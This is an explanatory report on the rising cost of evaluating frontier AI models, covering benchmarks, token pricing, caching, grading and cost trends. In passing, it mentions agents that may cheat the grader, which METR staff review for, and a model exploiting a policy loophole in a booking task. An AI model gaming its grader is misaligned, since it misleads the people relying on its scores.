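# The rising cost of evaluating frontier AI models

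## What an evaluation of a frontier model involves and who pays for it

To evaluate an AI model, a tester gives it inputs and scores its outputs. The models discussed here are language models, which read text and write text in reply. Most published scores for them come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so testers can compare models released a year apart. Testing frontier models, which are among the most capable available at a given date, used to be a minor expense. It now costs enough to limit who can do it and how many published results others can check.

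### Questions and environments

The older kind of benchmark is a question-and-answer test, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions at the level of a doctoral student. The model writes an answer to each question, and a short program compares the answer with a key. The answers change nothing outside the test, and each question is independent of the others.

An agent test, by contrast, evaluates a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent receives a bug report from a real Python project and edits the project's code. The grader then runs the project's tests, and the agent passes only if its edits make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The grade depends on the state of the environment at the end, so if a flight-booking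 agent writes "Your flight has been booked", the grader checks the database for a reservation.

These tests can last a long time. OpenAI's MLE-bench has 75 data-science competitions and gives the agent 24 hours for each. They are also harder to grade. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer.

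### The terms in which testers count and pay

A *token* is the unit of text a model reads and writes. A sample usage record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows 75 tokens of input and 1,186 of output. Outside users send requests to a model through an API, a paid connection between their software and the provider's, and the *API price* is what the provider charges them per token. The provider's own computing cost may be quite different.

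*Reasoning tokens* are the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI hides them but bills them as output. In the same record, they make up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, so the user paid for all 1,186 but could read at most 162. OpenAI says models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Claude Code, for example, is a scaffold that turns a Claude model into a programming agent. The same model can score higher or lower in a different scaffold, so an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together.

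An *attempt* is one try by a model or agent at one task. An agent that starts afresh on the same bug six times has made six attempts. A *run* is one pass of one model and scaffold through all the tasks of a benchmark, so trying each bug in a fifty-bug benchmark once makes one run. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial", and other papers call it a "rollout" or "trajectory". Some testers call it a "run", so a published price per run may cover only one attempt at one task.

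A *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens an agent may use in one attempt before the tester's software stops it. If the budget is two million tokens and the agent uses them all with the bug half repaired, it fails the task, but the tester still pays for the attempt. In an extreme case described by OpenAI, a reasoning model reaches its token cap before it writes any visible text.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, developed the measure and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time and finds where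 the curve crosses 50%.

The two-hour figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

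When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models scored around 50 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Finding the limits of such models requires tasks that would take a skilled person days.

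### Who runs evaluations, and with whose money

Developers probably do most of the testing. They test during training to see whether a change has helped, and after release to check whether anything has got worse. Several also publish safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards before release if a model scores above a set threshold for dangerous capability. Developers run these tests on their own computers, so they pay for the computation rather than the API price.

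Governments have set up their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Few outside testers have resources on that scale. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests models before and after deployment, looks for weaknesses in their safeguards and works with the companies to fix them.

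METR is a more typical case, and its account of a time-horizon evaluation shows how much staff time the work takes. Staff first try the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures. They then launch six attempts at every task, roughly 1,000 in all. In theory the attempts finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review the attempts in which the agent may have cheated the grader. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a measurement.

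University groups mostly test models to compare them publicly or to improve evaluation methods. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), from a Princeton team, aims to improve the methods by separating two purposes that a single score tends to blur. Researchers want to know which change to a model raised its accuracy, while programmers choosing a model for a product want to know what that accuracy costs in dollars. The team acknowledges computing support from OpenAI's researcher access programme, and academics often test a company's models partly on credits from that company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts such credits as only partial control over the means of testing, because the provider can withdraw them.

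Commercial testers answer questions like the programmer's. The best known is Artificial Analysis, which runs many models through the same benchmarks and publishes rankings. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) attribute the rise of such firms to their having the capital to pay for tests that academic groups can no longer afford. The firms also hide some of what they learn, including benchmark costs and past prices, or make it hard to get.

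Outside evaluations of unreleased models mostly happen when a developer invites them or commissions and pays for them. In both cases the developer's side controls the terms, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) points out. New laws change this only in part. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates an official status for independent verifiers but does not require any company to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 does require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. But the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026), which an auditor could perhaps check without rerunning any benchmarks.

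### From HELM to reasoning models and agents

Histories of these costs usually start with HELM, a 2022 Stanford project. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) reported that developers had been choosing their own benchmarks, so some prominent models had no test in common. The team tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, under the same conditions.

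They also published what the evaluation cost, which few did then. It used 12.2 billion tokens across 17.4 million queries, or about 700 per query. The commercial APIs charged $38,001 in total, with fees for a single model ranging from $85 to $10,926. The models with downloadable weights, which the team could run itself, used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the total cost at roughly $100,000, which implies a little over $3 per GPU-hour.

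That was a significant expense for a university, but it was small for the field, where training a frontier model can cost $50 million to $100 million. Even then, a group that saved a small model at 154 stages of its training and tested every copy could spend more on the tests than on the training.

The first of two changes that upset the old proportion came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out that day that users are billed for reasoning tokens they cannot see. OpenAI was already suggesting that users set aside about 25,000 of these tokens for a suitable prompt, some 35 times the length of an average HELM query. When Artificial Analysis ran seven popular benchmarks, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 million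 for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news summary of those figures, puts the cost of testing o1 at $2,767.

The second change was the move to agents. An agent reads the results of its own actions and acts again, perhaps for hours, and the tester pays for every step. One Princeton-led leaderboard cost about $40,000 to run, for some 21,700 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks.

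### Cheaper and dearer at once

Falling prices have not stopped the cost of evaluating frontier models from rising. Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In the same data, the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

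Evaluation cost can be measured in two ways. The *cost at a fixed score* is the lowest price, on a given date, of running a benchmark on a model that reaches a chosen score. It falls because newer and smaller models match the previous year's best. The *frontier evaluation cost* is the price of running the benchmark on whichever model scores highest on that date. It rises when the new top model uses far more computation to get its higher score. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so evaluating the best model costs 10 times as much.

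Someone who only needs last year's capability can wait for its price to fall. Evaluators of the newest models have to test them while they are still expensive, because by the time the same performance is cheap, those models are no longer at the frontier.

### Why outsiders need to repeat a test

Benchmark scores are easy to get wrong, and the errors are often found only when someone else checks. In the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The Princeton-led leaderboard had to withdraw one of its scaffolds in December 2025, after its logs showed that test data had leaked into the scaffold. *AI Agents That Matter* found faults that had inflated the reported accuracy in published evaluations on two other popular benchmarks. Such errors can happen without bad faith, and other people found these because they had the tasks,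 the logs or the means to rerun the test.

A *re-run* is a repetition of a published evaluation by someone other than those who first reported it. Developers make only weak commitments to re-runs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' policies, gave OpenAI a score of 25% for third-party replication because the company committed to working with outside evaluators only where it judged deeper testing warranted, and then only "when available and feasible".

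Inviting evaluators inside the company partly addresses the difficulty, because they can study internal safeguards that no test through an API will reveal. But readers of their reports may be no better able to verify the findings than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but the public has to decide whether to trust those conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence.

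Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence, along with freedom of judgement and the means to continue over time. Taking part in a test that someone else runs does not meet this condition. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record does not show Kenya running a model, and it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone.

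An outside group also has to pay again for each release it wants to cover, because a finding about one version of a model does not automatically hold for the next, as Kalkar and colleagues stress. It has to test early, at the frontier price, for the results to serve as a warning. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier argued that a capability which only the most expensive model has today will soon be cheap enough for a great many people to use. Cottier put the cost of thorough and timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

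## Working out the bill for one evaluation

A tester can estimate most of an evaluation's cost before paying for it. The calculation has the same form for every benchmark:

> bill = tasks × repeats × (new input tokens × price + cached input tokens × price + output tokens × price) + grading + machine time + fixed costs

Multiplying tasks by repeats gives the number of attempts, and the expression in brackets gives the average token cost of one attempt. *New input* is text that the provider processes for the first time, such as the task's instructions or the result of a command the agent has run. *Cached input* is text that the provider has kept in processed form from an earlier request, and it costs much less. *Output* is everything the model writes, including its reasoning tokens.

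Grading is almost free when a short program checks the answer, but it can cost more than running the agent when a second model does the grading. Machine time is the cost of renting the computers the agent works on, and some benchmarks require computers with GPUs. Fixed costs stay the same no matter how many models the tester evaluates.

Most of the fixed cost is people's time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team built shared software for the job. Writing and checking new tasks takes much longer. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, needed more than 5,000 person-hours of labelling to cover 305 tasks. Models can now write tasks cheaply, at about $0.64 each for the security tasks in *SecProbe* (2026), but someone still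 has to check them. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), experts spent 58 hours inspecting samples of machine-written questions on machine learning and 60 hours on finance, or about 24 minutes per question.

### Why agents read far more than they write

A model retains nothing between requests, so at every step the scaffold resends the task and every earlier command and result. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. The first request then contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. Over 100 steps the scaffold sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new.

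The total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of steps. An attempt of 200 steps sends 40.2 million tokens, about four times as many as an attempt of 100 steps.

Caching removes most of this expense. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Storing text in the cache costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep it for five minutes, which comes to $10 per million here. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step and the tools supply the rest, the 100-step attempt costs:

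| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent for the first time (0.2 million tokens) | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| Text sent again (9.9 million tokens) | $79.20 | $1.98 |
| Text the model writes (0.05 million tokens) | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total for one attempt | $82.80 | $5.98 |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the difference is between $8,280 and $598 for one run.

The saving from caching depends on the model. Fable 5.2's cache price is 2.5% of its input price, but Anthropic charges 5% on Claude Opus 5.5, and its standard rate is 10%. At 10%, the same attempt would cost $11.92.

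The saving also depends on how fast the agent works. If a command runs for longer than five minutes, the stored text expires and the scaffold has to store the whole history again. At step 50 that costs $1.00, compared with 2 cents to read the history from the cache. An agent that trains models or compiles large programs may have many such pauses. Anthropic will keep text for an hour at twice the input price, which adds $1.20 to the example, so the longer storage saves money after about two pauses. Scaffolds that shorten or rewrite the history to save space can also lose the discount, because text can be read from the cache only if everything before it is unchanged.

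Providers also give a discount for *batch processing*, in which the user submits many requests together and waits for the answers. Anthropic halves its prices for this. On its rate card for the slightly older Fable 5.1 generation, the discount covers cache storage and cache reads as well as ordinary input and output, so a tester can combine the batch and caching discounts.

Batches suit question-and-answer tests, where every request is ready at the start. Most of the cost of these tests comes from output. At Fable 5.2's prices, a thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per question, would cost $4 for input and $400 for output, or half that in a batch. Agents can rarely use the discount because they need the reply to each request before sending the next, and waiting in a queue a hundred times would take far too long.

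### Estimating the terms from a pilot

A pilot of ten or twenty attempts provides most of the numbers. The tester runs the model and scaffold on tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, then reads the token counts from the provider's usage records. The pilot also shows the grader's token use and how many hours each machine was on.

The pilot has to use the model the tester intends to evaluate. A trial with a cheap model will show whether the software works, but not what an expensive model will cost. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists average costs per task on one set of programming problems, ranging from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32.00 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort.

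The total cost of an evaluation is the mean cost per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. Using the median instead usually gives too low a total, because the median doesn't reflect how expensive the longest attempts are. Basing the estimate on the average number of steps also makes it too low. The agent attempts that Wang and colleagues collected averaged 55 steps but ranged from 5 to 149. The amount of resent text grows with the square of the number of steps, so an estimate based on 55 steps would miss more than a quarter of that text.

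A small pilot still gives an imprecise cost estimate. If the standard deviation of the cost per attempt is as large as the mean, the standard error from twenty attempts is about 22% of the mean, so a contingency of 40% or 50% would be reasonable. A token budget for each attempt limits the maximum cost, but it can also change the score.

### What published evaluations have cost

The most detailed public accounts come from the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Its software recorded every call to a model, labelled it with its task, and multiplied the tokens by the provider's list price. The prices date from September 2025 and the models are older still, so the amounts are out of date, but the variation between them is still informative.

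HAL cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each, but that average is a poor guide to the cost of any particular benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues spent an average of $13 per run on a test of scientific data analysis and more than $450 per run on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web test because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

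Ndzomga later took the costs of individual runs from HAL's records:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | serves airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduces results from published code | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
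| GAIA | answers questions that need web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | repairs bugs | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The 242 runs in these records cost about $46,000. That total comes from Ndzomga, a HAL co-author who used HAL's own data, which had grown since the first paper. Hugging Face is therefore wrong to describe it as an independent reproduction of HAL's figure.

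The GAIA maximum of $2,829 is 20 times the median and does not account for any savings from caching. Hugging Face identifies the run as OpenAI's o3 in a general-purpose scaffold. It answered only 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent reached 57.6% for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40% for $1,577.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes Exgentic, a more systematic comparison of agent configurations by Bandel and colleagues, which combined five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. The sweep cost $22,000, and the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks. Hugging Face takes this as evidence that scaffold choice is a main driver of cost. That may be right, but the configurations also used different models, so the 33-fold spread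 cannot be attributed to scaffolds alone. Among the closed models in the study, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the agent design did. A price quoted for a benchmark therefore means little for budgeting without both the model and the scaffold.

Costs from the second half of 2026 fall in a similar range. Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on their 305 desktop tasks in September, and their cost figures account for caching. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol cost $9.56 per task, or about $2,900 for the run, and Claude Opus 5 cost $3.36 per task, or about $1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna cost $0.51 per task, or about $156 for the run, yet it completed 74.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.8% for Sol. Running all 14 models once cost roughly $12,800 in total.

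*SecProbe*, also from September, budgets about $5,000 to run nine models, each in two scaffolds, once on each of 353 security tasks. That is 6,354 attempts at about $0.79 each. The budget includes a contingency, so the actual cost may be lower.

### When a model does the grading

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, built a grader from a language model. They put the cost of a 12-hour attempt with OpenAI's o1 at $400 and the cost of grading it at $66. Each agent also had the use of an A10, a mid-range data-centre GPU, which Hugging Face prices at $1.50 an hour. One run therefore costs:

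| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tokens | 20 papers × $400 | $8,000 |
| Grader's tokens | 20 papers × $66 | $1,320 |
| GPU time | 20 papers × 12 hours × $1.50 | $360 |
| Total | | $9,680 |

This is close to Hugging Face's figure of roughly $9,500. The testers also rerun the agent's code on a fresh machine after each attempt, but the average script finished in five and a half minutes, so the extra GPU time costs only a few dollars.

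The agents' spending on paid models could be a much larger item. Some of the papers' experiments use such models, so the agents received access to an OpenAI account with $1,000 in it for each paper. That allows up to $20,000 of spending across 20 papers, and someone copying the set-up would want a lower limit.

The prices are from early 2025 and o1 is long out of date, but grading costs still arise in the same way. The benchmark has 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper, and the grader assesses each one in a separate request that includes the paper, the full list of criteria and the most relevant code files. Grading one paper takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Much of the input is the same text sent hundreds of times, so grading is another good use for a cache.

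The choice of grader affects the bill more than any discount. Starace and colleagues compared several models' grades with human grades using F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The o3-mini model scored 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. The o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, which would make the grading bill $16,600, twice what the agent costs. GPT-4o scored lower than o3-mini and cost more, at 0.73 and $120.

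PaperBench has a reduced version that grades the code without running it. Running the agent on this version costs about $4,000, and grading costs $10 per paper. The reduced version saves money but provides less information, since o1's results on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48).

Wang and colleagues cut the cost of grading their desktop tasks by sending the grader each entire attempt, with up to hundreds of screenshots, in a single request. They had first asked the grader about every step and every subgoal separately, which meant thousands of requests for a long attempt. Grading all 305 tasks this way with GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest effort costs about $250, or $0.82 per task.

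Grading adds little to the bill for the more expensive agents. But GPT-5.6-Luna costs only $0.51 per task as an agent, so grading its work costs more than producing it. Luna can also serve as the grader, for about $15 per run. Its grades match the human labels on 91.2% of subgoals, compared with 94.1% for Sol and 95.6% for a second human. Whether the cheaper grader is good enough depends on how small a difference between agents the tester needs to detect.

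### Tests that train models

Some benchmarks require the agent to train models, so evaluators would still have to pay for hardware even if token prices fell. Each of MLE-bench's data-science competitions, for example, uses an A10 GPU for up to 24 hours. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) calculate that one run of all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which is $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. Their best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Hugging Face estimates the total cost at roughly $5,500, so tokens account for about half.

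That total is out of date, because nobody would choose o1-preview today. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same number of tokens would cost $1,620 even without caching, and the GPU-hours would still cost $2,700.

However, the machine bill depends partly on the tester's choices. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on three different machines, its results did not clearly differ. It won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. In several logs from the two-GPU machine, they found no attempt to use the second GPU. Two of the three scaffolds they tested often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. A pilot that records GPU use and actual running time could save a good deal of rent. The GPT-4o result is only a reason to run such a pilot, because stronger agents may make better use of the hardware.

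Researchers still use the 24-hour format. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an agent that won medals in 70% of the competitions, averaged over three 24-hour runs of each. Those runs could take up to 5,400 hours of machine time in total. For each successful attempt, the published costs include only the spending up to the first result good enough for a medal, so they leave out the rest of the attempt, and machine costs are separate.

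High costs also affect which comparisons researchers make. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) took competing agents' MLE-bench scores from published results because complete runs were too expensive. Its own agent had two RTX 4090 GPUs, while the benchmark's original set-up had one A10.

The Well, a collection of simulated physics data, is an example from outside language models. To test a new type of neural network on it, researchers train the network on each of 16 datasets. *The Well* (2024) tried five learning rates, a setting that controls how fast a network changes during training, and limited each training run to 12 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. Testing one type of network therefore takes up to 12 × 5 × 16 = 960 GPU-hours, or about $2,400 at Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour. Testing four types takes up to 3,840 GPU-hours, or about $9,600.

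*PhysiX* (2025) counts the same work differently. It gives 96 H100-hours for eight of the datasets because it counts one successful 12-hour training run for each and leaves out the search for a learning rate. Including the search would raise the total to 480 H100-hours. Both counts are legitimate, but a newcomer would need to budget for the larger one.

### How budgets go wrong

After the pilot, a tester should compare the provider's invoice with the total in the evaluation's logs. A gap usually comes from retries, grading or caching.

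Failed attempts are the hardest to notice, because they can look like wrong answers. Providers limit how many requests a user may send per minute, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents gave up without reporting an error when they reached the limit. The benchmark then marked the task as failed. The tester pays for the attempt, gets a score that is too low and has to pay again to correct it. In the logs, such attempts are unusually short and end just after a rate-limit error, or end without any answer. Crashed browsers and missing files leave similar traces.

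Automatic retries appear as several nearly identical requests in a row, or as more attempts at a task than the tester planned. They are most expensive late in an attempt. Resending the last request of the 100-step example costs $1.60 if the history is not in the cache.

The cost of grading is easy to overlook when the agent and the grader use separate software, because the agent's logs don't include it. The invoice lists the charges under the grading model's name. Giving the grader its own account key separates its charges from the agent's. The grader's logs also show whether it had to grade the same attempt more than once.

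A tester can spot missed cache discounts in the usage record for each request. Anthropic's 2025 documentation lists separate counts for ordinary input, text written to the cache and text read from it. One sample record has 250,000 tokens of ordinary input and zeros for both cache counts. At Fable 5.2's prices, that input would cost $2.00, compared with $0.05 if all of it came from the cache. As an agent works, the cache-read count should rise at every step. If it stays at zero, or returns to zero after a long pause, the tester is paying full price for text already sent.

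The opposite error inflates published costs. HAL's cost calculations for SWE-Agent, one of its programming scaffolds, used the full price for tokens that came from the cache. A reader who budgets from those figures may set aside too much money.

Long requests can also carry a surcharge. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic charged a higher rate for the whole request if it had more than 200,000 input tokens, including cached tokens. The example agent would have exceeded that limit at step 101. Wang and colleagues priced all their runs at the lowest rate for request length, so their figures may be slightly too low for the longest tasks.

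Evaluation spending sometimes produces unusable results. Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 on the airline-test scaffold before withdrawing it because its files contained leaked test data. The leaked data was there from the start, and they might have caught it for a few dollars by reading the first few logs closely.

Spending and rate limits can also prevent testers from running evaluations they can afford. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Anthropic's default limit in 2025 was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, and larger evaluations needed special approval. Starace and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their PaperBench results because rate limits kept them from finishing the experiments.

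## Measuring how fast the bill is growing

A tester can run a pilot to find out what an evaluation costs now, but planning next year's evaluations also requires knowing how fast that cost is changing. Published rates can all be true even when they seem to contradict each other, because they measure different things. In recent estimates, token prices fell 41% in about six months, the price per completed task has stopped falling, the cost of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, and the cost of running the best models rises by as much as 18-fold a year.

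### Token prices, fixed scores and the best model

Token prices are the easiest of these to look up, but averages can mislead. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. The share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, so part of the saving probably came from switching to cheaper models, which evaluators can't do when they have to test a particular model.

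The price of a given model changes little after release. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a proprietary model's token price changed after release. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and found that prices fell by only about 10% a year. Waiting to re-run an evaluation on the same model therefore saves little. With older open models, waiting can raise the cost, because the cheapest providers sometimes stop offering them.

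The cost at a fixed score falls much faster, because the tester may use any model that reaches the score. This cost depends on both the number of tokens the model needs and the price per token. METR (2026) defines a similar measure for a single agent, the minimum spending needed for the agent to reach a target score. The measure has no finite value if the agent can't reach the score no matter how much is spent.

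The cost of reaching a given score can fall even as the price per token rises. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Token use fell more than 8-fold but the cost fell only about 3-fold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much.

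The frontier evaluation cost can rise even while computation gets cheaper, and Gundlach and colleagues' example of this is easier to follow with some invented amounts. Suppose a run on the best model takes 100 units of computation at $1 each. A year later computation costs a tenth as much, but the new best model uses 100 times as much of it to score one percentage point higher:

| | At the start | A year later |
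|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit of computation | $1 | $0.10 |
| Cost of reaching the old record | 100 units, $100 | 100 units, $10 |
| Cost of running the best model | 100 units, $100 | 10,000 units, $1,000 |

### How Gundlach and colleagues measured the fall

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reconstructed past bills from two sources. They took each model's lowest input and output token prices between April 2024 and November 2025 from Artificial Analysis, using old copies of its pages in the Internet Archive. Epoch AI publishes the number of tokens that models used in its benchmark runs. The team multiplied the tokens by the prices, then divided by the number of repeats to get the cost of a single run, because Epoch repeats many benchmarks 8 to 16 times per model.

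They did this for GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When a model's price changed, they counted the new price as a separate data point. The datasets range from 21 points from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified to 138 points from 93 models for GPQA-Diamond.

To estimate the fall in cost at a fixed score, they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

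> log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The *logit* of a score *s* is log(*s* / (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 93% counts about as much as one from 50% to 60%. The team chose it because benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation used, then level off near the top.

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more it costs to get a higher score. The coefficient of interest, β₂, is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost when the score stays the same. If β₂ is −1.67 with natural logarithms, for example, a given score costs e^−1.67, or about 19%, of what it did a year earlier, which is a 5.3-fold fall.

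The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The team also fitted the equation to all the models. The table gives the yearly fall in cost, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Benchmark | Models that improved on score or price | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
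| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below 1 means the cost rose. The main SWE-bench Verified estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval runs from an annual cost increase of almost half to a 32-fold annual decrease. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that these data are consistent with no progress. The evidence that costs fell is much stronger for GPQA-Diamond and AIME, but even those intervals are probably too narrow. This is because the equation treats every data point as independent, although a model whose price changed several times contributes several points.

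The choice of models also affects the result, because the main estimates keep a later model with the same score as an earlier one only if it is cheaper. This selection favours finding a fall in price. That is reasonable for a buyer who always picks the cheapest adequate model, but the estimates for all models are a better guide for someone who has to test a range of models regardless of price.

The cost also fell fastest for performance near the frontier. When the team grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

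### The cost of running the best model

Gundlach and colleagues tracked the frontier evaluation cost by plotting the cost of a run on each model that set a new record. They describe the growth as roughly exponential, "on the order of" 3- to 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks. The range appears in the revision dated 24 March 2026, but the data still end in November 2025. At these rates, the cost doubles about every three to seven and a half months.

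The abstract can confuse readers because it uses "frontier models" for two different groups. The models that get 5 to 10 times cheaper each year are those with the best combination of score and price, many of them small, while the ones that get 3 to 18 times more expensive are those with the highest scores.

Together, the two rates imply that the newest performance costs much more than last year's. If the best model's bill triples in a year while the cost of matching the old record falls 5-fold, the new record then costs 15 times as much as the old one. If the bill rises 18-fold and the cost of matching the old record falls 10-fold, the new record costs 180 times as much.

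The extra spending seems to have mattered most on GPQA-Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose with and without adjusting for the cost of each run. Without the adjustment, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to take a model from 50% to 79%. At a constant cost, they rose by 0.68 logits a year, enough to take it from 50% to 66%. A tester who had capped spending on each run would therefore have missed a lot of the progress on GPQA-Diamond. The adjustment made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

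The range of 3 to 18 is much weaker evidence than the estimates of the fall. It has no confidence interval, and it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. With so few models, a single expensive one can change the rate a great deal. If the first record-holder cost $10 to run and the last, 18 months later, cost $100, the bill would have grown 4.6-fold a year. If the developer had chosen a longer reasoning setting for the last model, and it had cost $300 to run, the estimate would roughly double to 9.7-fold.

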